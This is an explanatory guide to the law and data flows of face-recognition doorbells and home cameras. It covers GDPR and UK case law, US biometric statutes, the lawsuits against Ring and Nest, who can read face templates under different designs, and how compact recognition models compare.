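Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows someone to be identified. A doorbell that identifies callers therefore comes under different rules from one that only films them, even if both have the same camera and view.

Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. For cameras, the two exceptions that matter most are the person's explicit consent and a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The operator's "legitimate interests" can justify ordinary security filming, but they are not one of the exceptions. Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning everyone who entered some of its shops, including children, to find people whom courts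 had barred.

Consent must also be freely given, so a landlord who relies on it has to keep the fobs working. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives two examples in its guidelines on video devices. A concert hall that offers separate entrances with and without face recognition must place the cameras so that they don't capture templates of people using the ordinary entrance. The second example is a hotel that wants to recognise VIPs who have agreed to it. The Board considers this unlawful unless every other guest the camera scans has also agreed.

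The GDPR does not apply to a private individual engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU held that this exemption does not cover a camera that points outwards from a home and films even part of a public space. František Ryneš had fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after someone broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The recording helped police to identify two suspects, one of whom objected to the filming.

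Ryneš's camera only filmed people, and the Court noted that a homeowner's legitimate interests might still justify that. A homeowner whose doorbell identifies people on the pavement has a weaker case, because legitimate interests cannot satisfy Article 9. Explicit consent is about the only exception available, and passers-by haven't given it. Pointing the lens only at the porch makes the household exemption easier to claim. It is less clear whether the exemption then covers callers on the homeowner's own land, since the judgment concerned public space.

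The exemption also protects only the householder. The GDPR's recitals state that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, if they act as controllers or processors of the data. Where the faces are matched can therefore change the supplier's obligations, but not the householder's. A supplier that matches faces in its own data centre handles the visitors' data and must comply with the regulation. A company that only sold the camera and never receives the data has a good argument that the regulation does not apply to it.

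### Britain after Bridges

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's live face recognition cameras twice, while shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He wasn't on a watchlist, and the system almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match. The police treated this deletion as an important safeguard.

The High Court held in 2019 that even such a brief scan interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the software must extract biometric data from a face before discarding them. The Court of Appeal worked from the same premise in August 2020. A police force in England or Wales therefore cannot argue that deleting the data immediately avoids interfering with the private lives of people it scans.

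Bridges won in the Court of Appeal on three of his five grounds. The force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's assessment of the data protection risks was defective because the force wrongly assumed that its policies met Article 8. It had also never taken the reasonable steps that its equality duty required to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

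The Court did, however, find that the two deployments had been proportionate. It considered the effect on each passer-by negligible, and held that multiplying that effect by the number of people scanned did not make it weighty. Operators therefore still need a legal basis even if they delete the data, but deletion helps those who have one to show that the scanning is proportionate.

Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a newer challenge. Officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 after a false match. The claimants argued that the Met's policy still let officers deploy the cameras almost anywhere, one of the faults identified in *Bridges*. The High Court heard the case in January 2026. A force planning a deployment should read *Bridges* alongside the outcome of that case and any appeal.

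The government consulted on a dedicated legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. When the consultation opened, no statute specifically governed live face recognition by police. Forces relied on their general common-law powers, within limits set by human rights, data protection and equality law. Without a specific Act to rely on, a force has to show that its own policy is tight enough.

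British householders come under the UK's version of the GDPR, which kept the household exemption. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court judge accepted that security could justify the incidental filming of a neighbour by a Ring doorbell, but found that its microphone picked up conversations from too far away. That doorbell did not recognise faces, but Ring launched face recognition in Britain in April 2026, so the same argument can now arise over face templates, which face stricter legal requirements.

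### Illinois, Texas and Portland

The United States has no general federal law on face recognition, so the rules depend on the state and sometimes the city. Three of the strictest laws differ in what they require and who can enforce them.

| | Illinois | Texas | Portland, Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Written notice and a written release before anyone collects a scan of face geometry | Notice and consent before anyone captures one for a commercial purpose | No face recognition by private parties in places open to the public |
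| Who enforces it | The people scanned, in court | The state attorney general | People harmed by a violation, in court |
| Possible cost | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one | Up to $25,000 per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per day, whichever is greater |

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to publish a schedule for destroying biometric data no later than three years after its last contact with the person. The state's supreme court held in 2019 that people can sue over a violation without proving any further harm. After employers who scanned the same workers every day faced very large claims, legislators amended the act in 2024 so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation. The act defines a private entity to include "any individual" and has no household exemption, so on a literal reading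 it covers a homeowner with a face-recognition doorbell as well as the doorbell's supplier.

The Texas law does not require written consent, and it lets the attorney general sue but not the person scanned. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle such a suit over face recognition in users' photographs.

Portland's ordinance, in force since January 2021, is closer to a ban. It applies even when people consent, with exceptions for unlocking one's own phone and for complying with other laws. Its definition of a public place excludes private residences, so it apparently doesn't cover a doorbell on a family house. A separate ordinance bars city departments from using the technology.

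Suppliers have responded differently to these laws. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), Ring does not offer its Familiar Faces feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland or Quebec, while Google's support page lists only Illinois. A householder should not assume the feature is lawful where they live just because it appears in the app.

Before Ring had face recognition, Michelle Wise sued on behalf of people without Ring cameras, which raised the question of whether the Illinois act protects people who never bought the product. She claimed that the company had collected passers-by's facial biometrics. Amazon replied that Ring could not identify these people and that the act covers only templates used for identification, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells*. A federal judge in Seattle let the case proceed because he could not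 yet determine whether Ring could identify them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ring Loses Bid to Dismiss Biometric Claims Over Doorbell Cameras* (2022).

The federal appeals court for the western states has since considered a similar point in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him, and the site computed a "face signature" for each face to see whether it matched a user. The court agreed that the Illinois act protects non-users. Zellmer still lost, because Facebook could not identify a non-user from the signature and did not keep it. A brief scan that identifies no one and is not stored may therefore fall outside the Illinois act, even though a similar scan by British police would engage Article 8. The new lawsuits concern a different case, in which a doorbell keeps a profile of an unnamed caller and recognises them the following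 week.

### The lawsuits over Ring and Nest

By early November 2026, no court had found Amazon or Google liable for the face recognition in their home cameras or certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. Most of the claims in the complaints are therefore allegations, though the companies have confirmed some of them.

Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. Hecht Partners' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ring's Familiar Faces feature scanned him without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives, and that Amazon still holds his face template. It proposes a class of everyone in the United States whose face data the feature collected. The complaint alleges that Ring has no established policy for children who pass its cameras. It cites the feature's absence from Illinois,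 Texas and Portland as evidence that Ring could follow stricter rules elsewhere and chose not to.

Ring has confirmed part of this account. In written answers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Ring (2025) said that the processing happens in the cloud and that the system deletes "unnamed profiles" if the person does not reappear within 30 to 180 days, depending on the customer's settings. The system therefore keeps profiles of people whom no householder has named. The claim that it kept one of Sigwalt is still an allegation.

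His lawyers based the claims on general laws because Virginia has no equivalent of the Illinois act. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* lists claims under Virginia's consumer protection, appropriation and computer crime statutes, and for intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment. The plaintiffs amended their complaint within about a week, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026). The case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon*, according to Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

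Amazon asked the court in September to dismiss the case. Its two main arguments are that the plaintiffs have not shown that the system processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broad state laws to create biometric claims that legislators did not authorise (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

The first ground has some basis, because a householder has to switch the feature on, so visiting a house with a Ring doorbell doesn't prove that the visitor's face was scanned. But visitors have no way to find out. The plaintiffs in a parallel case against Google argue that the company designed its system so that they could not discover which cameras had scanned them. Hardly any bystander will be able to sue if a court requires proof of scanning at the outset, but some may be able to provide it if the court first lets them obtain the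 company's records.

Amazon's second ground looks strong against the original Virginia claims. The complaint relies partly on the state's data protection act, but only the attorney general can enforce that act, and its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs and video. Virginia's courts have also recognised only one of the usual common-law privacy claims, for the commercial use of someone's name or likeness. The plaintiffs can reply that passing one privacy law did not repeal the older ones. That reply will probably be stronger in states whose common law protects privacy more broadly.

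California is one such state, and three cases against Google are proceeding there. Eight Virginia residents filed *Fennessy* on 29 June 2026, Barbara Trevino of Glendale, California, filed hers on 1 July, and *Miller* followed on 17 July. The plaintiffs allege that Nest's Familiar Face Detection analyses everyone in view, including children, and stores the results whether or not a face matches. Trevino relies on California law, including the state constitution's right to privacy, which binds private companies as well as the government. Her claims therefore depend less than Sigwalt's on reading a consumer statute broadly.

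Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, reports that Judge Edward Davila combined the three cases on 4 September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and gave the plaintiffs until 19 October to file a single amended complaint. Google's response was due on 1 December, according to SmarterArticles. None of these suits names a householder as a defendant, so any ruling will concern the suppliers' liability.

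### Can a householder consent for a visitor?

When the EFF asked Ring whether it would seek consent from anyone other than camera owners, Ring pointed to an app message reminding customers to comply with laws that may require consent before they identify people. Google similarly tells owners on its support page that they may need visitors' consent. Both suppliers leave householders to get permission, and a householder may conclude that turning the feature on is enough to make the scanning lawful.

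Householders can argue that they have a right to know who is at their front door. People already look through peepholes, recognise neighbours and remember callers who caused trouble. A visitor who rings the bell expects to be looked at, and software that announces "Chris is at the door" tells the householder little more than a glance would. If the law required a signed form from every stranger before the camera could check their face, no one could use the feature lawfully. Householders who are blind, or who live alone and fear a violent former partner, would lose a real benefit. The feature is also off by default, so the householder has deliberately chosen to use it. On this view, a clear sign at the gate is enough, because anyone who objects can choose not to enter.

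But consent has to come from the person whose interests are at stake, and a householder has no authority to consent for a courier. The comparison with a peephole also fails once the system stores a face template, particularly if the template goes to a company whose cameras are on thousands of other doors. Couriers can't realistically stay outside the gate either. Amazon's drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, and they would lose their jobs if they refused to approach doors with cameras. The office of Senator Ed Markey, who questioned Amazon about the feature, pointed out that a driver who wanted their face data deleted might have to ask at hundreds or thousands of homes.

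The text of the consent laws supports the visitors. The GDPR requires consent from the person the data describe, and Illinois requires a release from the person scanned or their authorised representative, so a householder's consent is not enough under either law. The European Data Protection Board has also rejected the argument that people make their biometric data public merely by walking into a camera's view. A sign at the gate might be more effective in Texas, where consent need not be in writing, but a courier who has to pass it to deliver a parcel has little choice.

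A similar question arose in the United States in 2019, when children sued Amazon because its voice assistant, Alexa, had recorded them at home. Amazon argued that the terms their parents had accepted also bound the children to settle disputes by private arbitration. According to the law firm Willkie, the federal court in Seattle rejected this argument. The ruling is only an analogy because it concerned an arbitration clause rather than consent to a face scan. But if a parent's acceptance did not bind a child in the same house, a stranger's acceptance is unlikely to bind a courier.

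The householder's best legal argument is therefore that no consent is needed, either because the household exemption applies or because the state has no law requiring it. This may well be correct in much of the United States, and Amazon makes a version of the argument in its second ground for dismissal. But the argument does not mean that the visitor has agreed to be scanned, and it fails where a statute requires consent from the person scanned. Legal Examiner's *Privacy Rights Lawsuits Target AI Facial Recognition in Ring, Nest Doorbell Cameras* notes that even in states with biometric laws, it is unsettled whether the homeowner, the manufacturer or the cloud provider must obtain that consent.

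Moving recognition onto the doorbell would help the supplier argue that it never collected the visitor's data, but the visitor would still not have consented. To be safe, a householder can leave recognition off and use ordinary alerts that someone is at the door. Asking friends before adding their names is considerate, and in some places the law requires it, but the doorbell would still scan a courier who hasn't agreed to it.

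## Trace who can see the data at each placement

A courier who never agreed to a face scan and a tenant who enrolled willingly both have an interest in who can see the result. A data map shows this for a particular system by listing each kind of data the camera produces, every place that holds a copy, and everyone who can read that copy.

### Map a single visit

The easiest way to draw the map is to follow one visit. Suppose a householder called Tom has a doorbell with face recognition and shares the app with his partner. At 10:14 on a Tuesday, a courier brings a parcel. The system can produce five kinds of data from the visit:

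- video of the courier, along with anyone else in view
- face crops, the small pictures of the courier's face that the software cuts from the video and that the app may show Tom so he can add a name
- a template, which the software computes from a crop
- a match record, such as "Sam at the front door" once Tom has added a name
- metadata, such as the time, the camera and the address on Tom's account

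For each item, Tom should list every machine that holds a copy, including phones, backups and the servers that relay alerts, and then find out who has the key to each encrypted copy. Suppliers often advertise encryption "in transit and at rest", meaning they encrypt data while it travels and while it is stored. This protects the data from a thief who taps the connection or steals a disk, but a supplier that has the keys can still read it. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* notes that Ring's standard encryption protects recordings from outsiders but not from Ring. End-to-end encryption keeps the supplier out too, because the users hold the keys.

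The five items need separate lines because a supplier can treat them differently. Ring's newest encryption, for instance, hides the picture but leaves a readable timestamp on each recording. Even without the picture, timestamps every morning and then none for two weeks in August suggest that a family is on holiday.

The table below shows who can see the data in three simple designs. Each design does all the computing, comparing and storing in one place: the doorbell, a hub in the house, or the supplier's data centre, where the supplier also holds the keys.

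| Who could read the data | Device | Fog (home hub) | Cloud, supplier-held keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder or operator | Video, crops, match records, metadata | The same | The same |
| Other account members | Whatever the app shows them | The same | The same |
| Supplier staff | Match records and metadata, if alerts pass through the supplier's servers in readable form | The same, plus any backup to which the supplier has the key | All five items |
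| Police with an order to the supplier | Whatever the supplier can read | Whatever the supplier can read | All five items |
| Intruder | All five items for one camera, after breaking into it | All five items for every camera on the hub | All five items for many homes after breaking into the supplier; whatever the app shows for one home with a stolen password |

Templates are missing from the first two rows because apps show people pictures and names, not the lists of numbers that make up templates. A householder can usually delete a template but not view it.

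Police can also take an order to the householder, who can open nearly everything under all three designs. Consumer Reports notes that they can still do this when end-to-end encryption prevents Ring from handing over the footage. Placement therefore affects whom the police have to ask. That matters to Tom because he learns of an order addressed to him, but it makes little difference to the courier.

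In a block of flats, the other account members may include the caretaker, the managing agent and a security contractor. Any of them may still have a login after leaving the job. Moving recognition onto the camera doesn't remove their access, because they can still open the app.

### Ability and permission

The map needs to list separately what each person can technically read and what a policy allows them to read. Suppliers' privacy statements often mix the two.

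Google states that face data from older Nest cameras, which it stores in the cloud, is encrypted and "is not accessed by Google". This describes Google's behavior, but Google may still hold a key. Ring promises customers in *Introducing Familiar Faces* that their face data is "never shared with anyone else". That promise covers only sharing, so Ring's own servers may still be able to read the data. Apple, by contrast, describes its home system as one in which it lacks the keys to face data.

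A statement about who can see the data describes a technical limit if it would still be true after an employee ignored the policy or a court ordered the company to hand over the data.

Permissions are still useful because regulators can punish a company that breaks a published promise, and access logs can expose an employee who looks at data without authority. But a company can change a policy quickly, without the new software or keys needed to remove a technical limit. Even a technical limit depends partly on the supplier, since most suppliers can update their cameras remotely. A claim that the supplier cannot read the data therefore usually means that it cannot do so with the software now installed.

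The same distinction applies inside the home. In Google's system, all home members can open the face library and may be able to sort its faces, though children under 13 in the United States have restricted access. In Ring's system, only the account owner can manage the library, but people who share the camera see the names in alerts. A former partner who is still on the account could therefore keep learning who visits, however well the supplier encrypts the data.

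### What Ring can read

Ring runs Familiar Faces in the cloud, so its servers need readable video to find faces. Until recently, Ring's standard encryption let its cloud services open any recording they stored. Amazon, which owns Ring, is replacing that encryption with Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE). The rollout began in September 2026, and when it is complete, TAKE will be the default for all customers.

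Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), a technical white paper, explains how the system works. A newer camera encrypts its video with a key that changes every five minutes. Ring receives a copy of each key in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a server that Ring's operators cannot log in to. The enclave releases the key only to features the customer has switched on, such as video search. Ring deletes its copy after 24 hours, but Tom's phone keeps one. If he watches Tuesday's clip a week later, his app gives Ring the key for as long as it takes to prepare the clip for playback. Older cameras can't encrypt video this way, so Ring does it when the video reaches its servers.

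This considerably reduces what Ring can read, since most of the recordings it stores are more than a day old. It also makes a stolen password less useful, because an intruder who signs in to an account can't open the video unless their device can also obtain the keys. But Ring can still process new video for a day, using programs that run outside the enclave. Ring says it is exploring moving them inside. Changing the encryption affects only new recordings, so Ring can presumably still read footage from before a customer switched to TAKE.

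The white paper covers video but does not explain how Ring protects face profiles, which contain face crops, a template and any name the householder has added. Ring's support page *Familiar Faces* states that the company stores profiles encrypted in the cloud, not on the cameras. To recognise the courier the following Tuesday, Ring's servers have to compare the new face with a template they made a week earlier, so they must be able to read that template. The 24-hour limit can't apply to templates in the same way unless Tom's app supplies a key for each comparison, and Ring describes no such step. When Ring loses its key to the video of the courier on Wednesday morning, it can therefore apparently still read the template.

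Ring also offers optional end-to-end encryption, under which it never receives the video keys. Customers who choose it lose Familiar Faces, video search and the ability to share a camera with other people. Ring could not recognise faces in its data centre without decrypting the video there. This conflict between privacy and recognition results from Ring's choice of cloud placement, and Apple's system avoids it by recognising faces on a hub in the home.

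### What police can get from Ring

Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* divide customer data into two classes. Police can obtain "non-content" information, such as a customer's name, address and billing details, with a subpoena or other binding order. Ring requires a search warrant for "content", such as video, but may respond without one in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury.

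The guidelines do not mention face profiles. A profile would presumably count as content, because Ring defines content as the data files stored in a user's account, but a householder or police force would have to ask to be sure. When Senator Ed Markey asked whether Amazon shares biometric data with the police, Ring (2025) referred him to the guidelines. It also told him that it has no way to give police live views and that it sends no biometric data through the service police departments use to contact residents in its Neighbors app. At the time, 2,723 police departments were on the service.

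The guidelines also state that Ring has no access to videos protected by TAKE. A Ring spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*, that the company would give police the encrypted files and non-video information. The encrypted files could still be useful to officers who also obtain the householder's phone.

It is less clear what would happen if a warrant arrived within the first 24 hours. According to the white paper, Ring's services open video during that time, while the guidelines treat all TAKE video as inaccessible. Both can be true if only automated features, and no employees, can obtain the keys. In that case, Ring can process the video but has deliberately built no way to hand it over, and a court might have to decide whether it can order Ring to build one.

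Police often don't need a template from Ring, because a householder can choose to share a clip with them through Ring's Community Requests feature, and they can compute their own template from the courier's face. If police serve a legal demand, Ring normally notifies the account owner before disclosing anything. In an emergency, it notifies the owner afterwards, with some exceptions. The person in the video receives no notice in either case.

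### How long Ring keeps an unnamed face

When Tom's doorbell detects a face it doesn't recognise, Ring creates a profile and puts it under "New Faces", where he can name it. Most couriers and passers-by the doorbell scans remain unnamed. In late 2025 Ring gave two different accounts of how long it keeps unnamed profiles, and its support page now gives a third.

Ring told the EFF that it removes face data after 30 to 180 days without a new sighting, but told Markey that it removes the data for unnamed faces after 30 days. According to the support page, the 30 days run from the last time the face was recognized, so each new sighting restarts the count.

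| Ring's statement | Unnamed person seen once | Unnamed courier who calls weekly | Named friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the EFF | Deleted after 30 to 180 days | Kept while the visits continue | Kept until the user deletes the profile, as far as the answer goes |
| Letter to Markey, November 2025 | Deleted after 30 days | Deleted after 30 days, read literally | Kept until the customer deletes the profile |
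| Current support page | Deleted after 30 days | Kept while the visits continue | Kept until the owner deletes the profile, or until the cameras have recognised nobody for 180 days |

The first two answers cannot describe the same rule, since a customer with a 180-day video setting would keep a stranger's profile for six months under the answer to the EFF and for one month under the letter to Markey. The current rule combines the shorter period from the letter with a count that restarts at each visit, as in the answer to the EFF. This is clearly better than the answer to the EFF for someone who passes once. But "deleted after 30 days" is misleading for a courier who comes every week, because the repeated visits keep the profile for years.

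The 180-day rule deletes the whole library of named faces only if the cameras have recognised nobody in that time. A friend who visited once in March stays in the library as long as the doorbell keeps recognising Tom's partner. Markey (2026) objected that owners could keep face scans indefinitely, and this is still true of named faces in an occupied home.

Turning the feature off stops recognition, but the profiles stay in the library for 180 days after the last recognition unless the owner deletes them. The same applies if the owner cancels the subscription.

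### Nest, onn and Apple

In Google's system, older Nest cameras and Walmart's onn cameras store face data in the cloud, while newer Nest cameras store it on the device, so access has to be traced separately for each group. For onn cameras, Google's support page does not name the company that runs the cloud service or holds the keys. A buyer should ask, because the answer determines whose staff could read the face templates and which company would receive a police order.

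The newer Nest cameras come closest to the device column of the table above. Google states that it encrypts the data in the cameras' memory and that nobody can remove or access that memory. If so, a burglar who stole a camera would find it hard to extract the faces. But three points still need checking.

Google does not explain what its "cleanup" of face data in the cloud involves. If the data travels to Google's servers, they may be able to read it briefly even though they do not store it. Nest cameras in one home also share a face library, so a household with both older and newer models should assume there is a copy in the cloud. Google gives the storage location only for face data. The video and match records need their own lines on the map, because the app marks recognised faces in the recorded video and lets the user filter it by face, and anyone who can read the video can compute new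 templates from it.

The map of a Nest home also needs an entry for the "additional signals", including body size and the colour of clothing, that Google uses to recognise people when their faces aren't visible. The newer cameras store these signals along with the face data, so a courier who looks away from the lens may still end up in a match record.

Apple stores nearly everything in its own data centres but can apparently read very little of it. The home hub looks for faces in each clip, then encrypts the clip with a new random key and uploads it. The key and the record of whom the hub recognised go to iCloud under end-to-end encryption. The face pictures that the hub uses for recognition have the same protection. They may come from earlier camera footage or, if the user agrees, from the user's photo collection, so a friend who has never been to the door may be enrolled from a holiday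 picture.

A police order to Apple should therefore produce encrypted clips and face data, and little else of use. Apple presumably still learns when a hub uploads a clip and the clip's size. An intruder would do better to attack the hub or one of the family's phones, where the readable copies are.

End-to-end encryption does not rule out access by the camera's maker. In October 2026 Apple announced a range of home devices, including a doorbell and cameras made by LG. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Home Collection*, quotes Apple's statement that the devices are encrypted end to end in its Home app and need no separate account. He also quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who found the partnership awkward because LG had just been caught up in a scandal over televisions that listened to the room while on standby. There is no evidence that the new cameras do anything similar. But a camera has to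 capture a readable picture before it can encrypt it, so the householder depends on whoever writes the camera's software. If the householder also connects the camera to its maker's own app, that app may create a second set of copies outside Apple's protection.

### Could the supplier search across cameras?

Ring's app already has a "People" filter that lets householders find every recording of a named face across their own cameras. In one house this is a convenience, but a landlord with cameras on every landing could use a similar filter to reconstruct a tenant's comings and goings. For an apartment block or a city, the first question is therefore whether the operator can run such a search. For home cameras, the greater concern is a search by the supplier across thousands of homes.

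In one numbered question, the EFF asked Ring whether it could identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face if the police compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this capability with the police. Ring's whole answer was "No."

The answer is best read as denying both points, and nothing in the public record shows it to be false. But it describes the tools Ring had at the time, and a company can truthfully deny having such a search while holding everything it would need to build one.

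The search would need templates that the supplier can read and compare, a record linking each template to a camera, and software to compare one face with all the templates. Familiar Faces already uses the first two for each household. Ring told the EFF that it uses "database isolation", which presumably keeps each customer's profiles separate from other customers'. This is a useful safeguard against mistakes and intruders, but it restricts Ring itself only as long as Ring maintains it.

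The amount of data would not be an obstacle. Ring allows 50 profiles per library. If its templates are of the typical size, about two kilobytes, the templates from a million full libraries would take up

1,000,000 × 50 × 2 kilobytes = 100 gigabytes

which would fit on a laptop. Accuracy would be more of a problem. Even if only one comparison in a million between different people produced a false match, a search of those 50 million templates would return about 50 wrong ones. Investigators could narrow the results by district or time of day, which is one reason why metadata belongs on the map.

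The search would also miss many people. Ring says its sharper cameras can recognise faces within three to four metres, and its ordinary high-definition ones within about two metres. The search would therefore find people who had come up to a door, such as couriers, carers, canvassers and friends, more reliably than people on the far pavement.

Concern about such a search grew in February 2026, when Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl. The feature looks for a lost dog in footage from Ring cameras across a neighbourhood. The EFF, in *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer in Ring’s Surveillance*, and Markey both argued that Ring could easily combine it with Familiar Faces to look for people. After the press obtained an internal email suggesting that Ring's cameras might one day help "zero out crime in neighborhoods", Ring said that Search Party is limited to lost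 pets and uses no human biometrics, according to Android Authority.

Ring also lets camera owners control what they share. In *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, pogueman explains that an owner whose camera seems to have seen the dog can send the clip, contact the dog's family or do nothing. This protects the owner, but it would give less protection to the person being searched for if Ring built the same feature for faces, because the software would already have found that person before asking the owner anything. Search Party shows that Ring can coordinate a search across many customers' cameras, though recognising dogs does not require the face profiles that a search for people would use.

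The next table compares what each supplier would have to change in order to search for a face across homes.

| System | Where the face data is | Who can read it there | What a search across homes would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Cloud | Ring's servers | New software on Ring's servers |
| Older Nest | Cloud | Google, if it holds the keys | New software on the servers |
| onn | Cloud | Whoever holds the keys | New software on the servers |
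| Newer Nest | Camera memory | The camera | An update that makes cameras run the search or send out face data |
| Apple | iCloud, with user-held keys | The users' devices | An update that makes hubs run the search or give up face data |

Such a search is relatively easy to run and hard to detect when the supplier stores the data centrally and holds the keys. The supplier already has the data, so it doesn't need to access any customer's camera, and a court can order it to hand over whatever it finds. TAKE reduces this risk for video, since Ring can no longer open old recordings by itself, but apparently not for the face profiles made from them.

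If the data is stored on the camera or under user-held keys, a supplier could still run the search by sending one person's template to every camera and having each report any match. But it would first have to write an update and install it on many devices, where security researchers might notice it. The supplier could also truthfully tell a court that it does not have the data.

### What a bystander can see or delete

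The courier cannot see an entry for their own face in any of these systems. Ring, Google and Apple give the camera's users access to the face library, but someone who only walks past has no login. The lack of a login is also a difficulty for the plaintiffs suing Amazon.

Ring told Markey that people who appear in someone else's recording should contact the owner of the device. A courier would therefore have to contact every owner on the round. Under the current design, deleting a profile does not stop the doorbell from detecting the same person again, so if Tom deletes the courier's profile on Tuesday evening, the doorbell can create a new one the following week. Unless Tom switches the feature off, the courier would have to ask again after every delivery. Only the account owner can delete a profile, so Tom's partner could not do it.

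In a Nest home, the person who answers the door is more likely to be able to help, since all adult members can open the library. They can delete one profile, along with the snapshots used for recognition, or erase the whole library. With a newer Nest camera, the courier has little reason to write to Google, because the face data is in the camera. Apple could not help either, because it cannot read the face data in iCloud and so cannot pick out the courier's. Only the household can do that, so user-held keys protect the courier from the supplier's staff but make the courier dependent on the householder.

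A supplier that holds the keys could in principle do more for bystanders by deleting a person's face from every library on a single request. To find the right profiles, it would need a picture of the person to compare with the profiles in every home. A supplier that built this search to honour deletion requests would also have the cross-camera search that the EFF asked about and that Ring says it cannot perform.

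A better solution is to keep nothing about people who don't match. If the doorbell discarded the courier's template as soon as the comparison failed, there would be no profile to find or delete, wherever recognition ran. Tom would lose the list of new faces waiting for names, and would have to ask his friends for a photograph to enrol them. The courier would still appear in the video, which Tom would have to delete separately.

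## Decide whether recognition can run on the camera

A courier can be more confident that a doorbell discards their face template if the template never leaves the doorbell. The camera then has to detect faces, compute templates and search the gallery itself, fast enough to be useful. A buyer can judge whether a camera can do this by asking about seven things.

| Test | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Model size | How many parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, does the recognition model have? |
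| Memory | Do the model, the gallery and the picture all fit in the camera's memory at once? |
| Speed | How long does it take from a face appearing to a result, with several people in view? |
| Power | How much does the camera draw while it waits, and while it works? |
| Accuracy | How many enrolled people does the model miss, at the operator's threshold and on pictures from this kind of camera? |
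| Gallery size | How many people must the camera recognise, now and in five years? |
| Updates | How does a new model or a changed gallery reach every camera, including one that is offline? |

The answers should describe the model that runs on the camera. The supplier may have a larger model in its data centre, but that model's test scores do not apply to the one on the camera.

### Compact models against large ones

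*FaceLiVTv2* (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of compact face recognition networks and reports their speed on an iPhone 15 Pro. The table compares three of them with two large networks trained on the same 17 million photographs. The strict-threshold results for the large networks come from *TopoFR* (2024), which introduced the largest network shown.

LFW is the standard set of good-quality face photographs. IJB-C is a harder set of web pictures and video frames of 3,531 people. The two IJB-C columns give the share of same-person comparisons that the model matched when the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one in 100,000.

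| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bytes each | Time per face on the phone | LFW | IJB-C, 1 in 10,000 | IJB-C, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLiVTv2-XS | 2.9 million | 12 MB | 0.43 ms | 99.63% | 91.25% | 75.27% |
| FaceLiVTv2-S | 4.6 million | 18 MB | 0.54 ms | 99.78% | 95.99% | 93.04% |
| FaceLiVTv2-L | 8.5 million | 34 MB | 0.71 ms | 99.80% | 96.59% | 94.52% |
| ArcFace, ResNet-50 | 43.6 million | 174 MB | 3.76 ms | 99.78% | 96.81% | 95.29% |
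| TopoFR, ResNet-200 | 118.8 million | 475 MB | 12.24 ms | 99.87% | 97.84% | 96.71% |

The best compact model comes close to the large ones. It missed about 34 in every 1,000 same-person comparisons at the looser threshold, against 22 for TopoFR, and 55 against 33 at the stricter one. Setyawan and colleagues state that their model slightly beats TopoFR on IJB-C, but their table swaps TopoFR's result on that test with its result on an older one. A still larger network, with 272 million parameters, ran out of memory on the phone.

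A buyer should give little weight to a supplier's LFW score. In the table, the smallest and largest models differ by 0.24 percentage points on LFW but by 21 points on IJB-C at the strict threshold. *TransFIRA+* (2026) describes LFW as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones.

A long watchlist needs a much stricter threshold than either of those in the table. When Setyawan and colleagues allowed only one false match in a million comparisons, the 4.6-million-parameter model matched 80% of same-person comparisons. Even at that rate, checking faces against a watchlist of 10,000 would produce false alerts for about 1% of people who aren't on it, or about 100 a day at a camera that sees 10,000 faces daily. In a laboratory test, Essex Police's software found 89% of the people on the list with about one false match in 100 million comparisons (0.017% of searches,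 divided by 18,000 images). The two tests used different pictures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a very small model is a poor choice for a long watchlist.

### Processor, memory and power

The number of arithmetic operations a model needs is an unreliable guide to its speed. EdgeFace-S, another compact model, needs almost exactly as many operations as FaceLiVTv2-L, yet it took 14 times as long on the phone. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for cameras and robots, it took only about a quarter longer. Buyers should therefore ask for timings on the camera's own chip.

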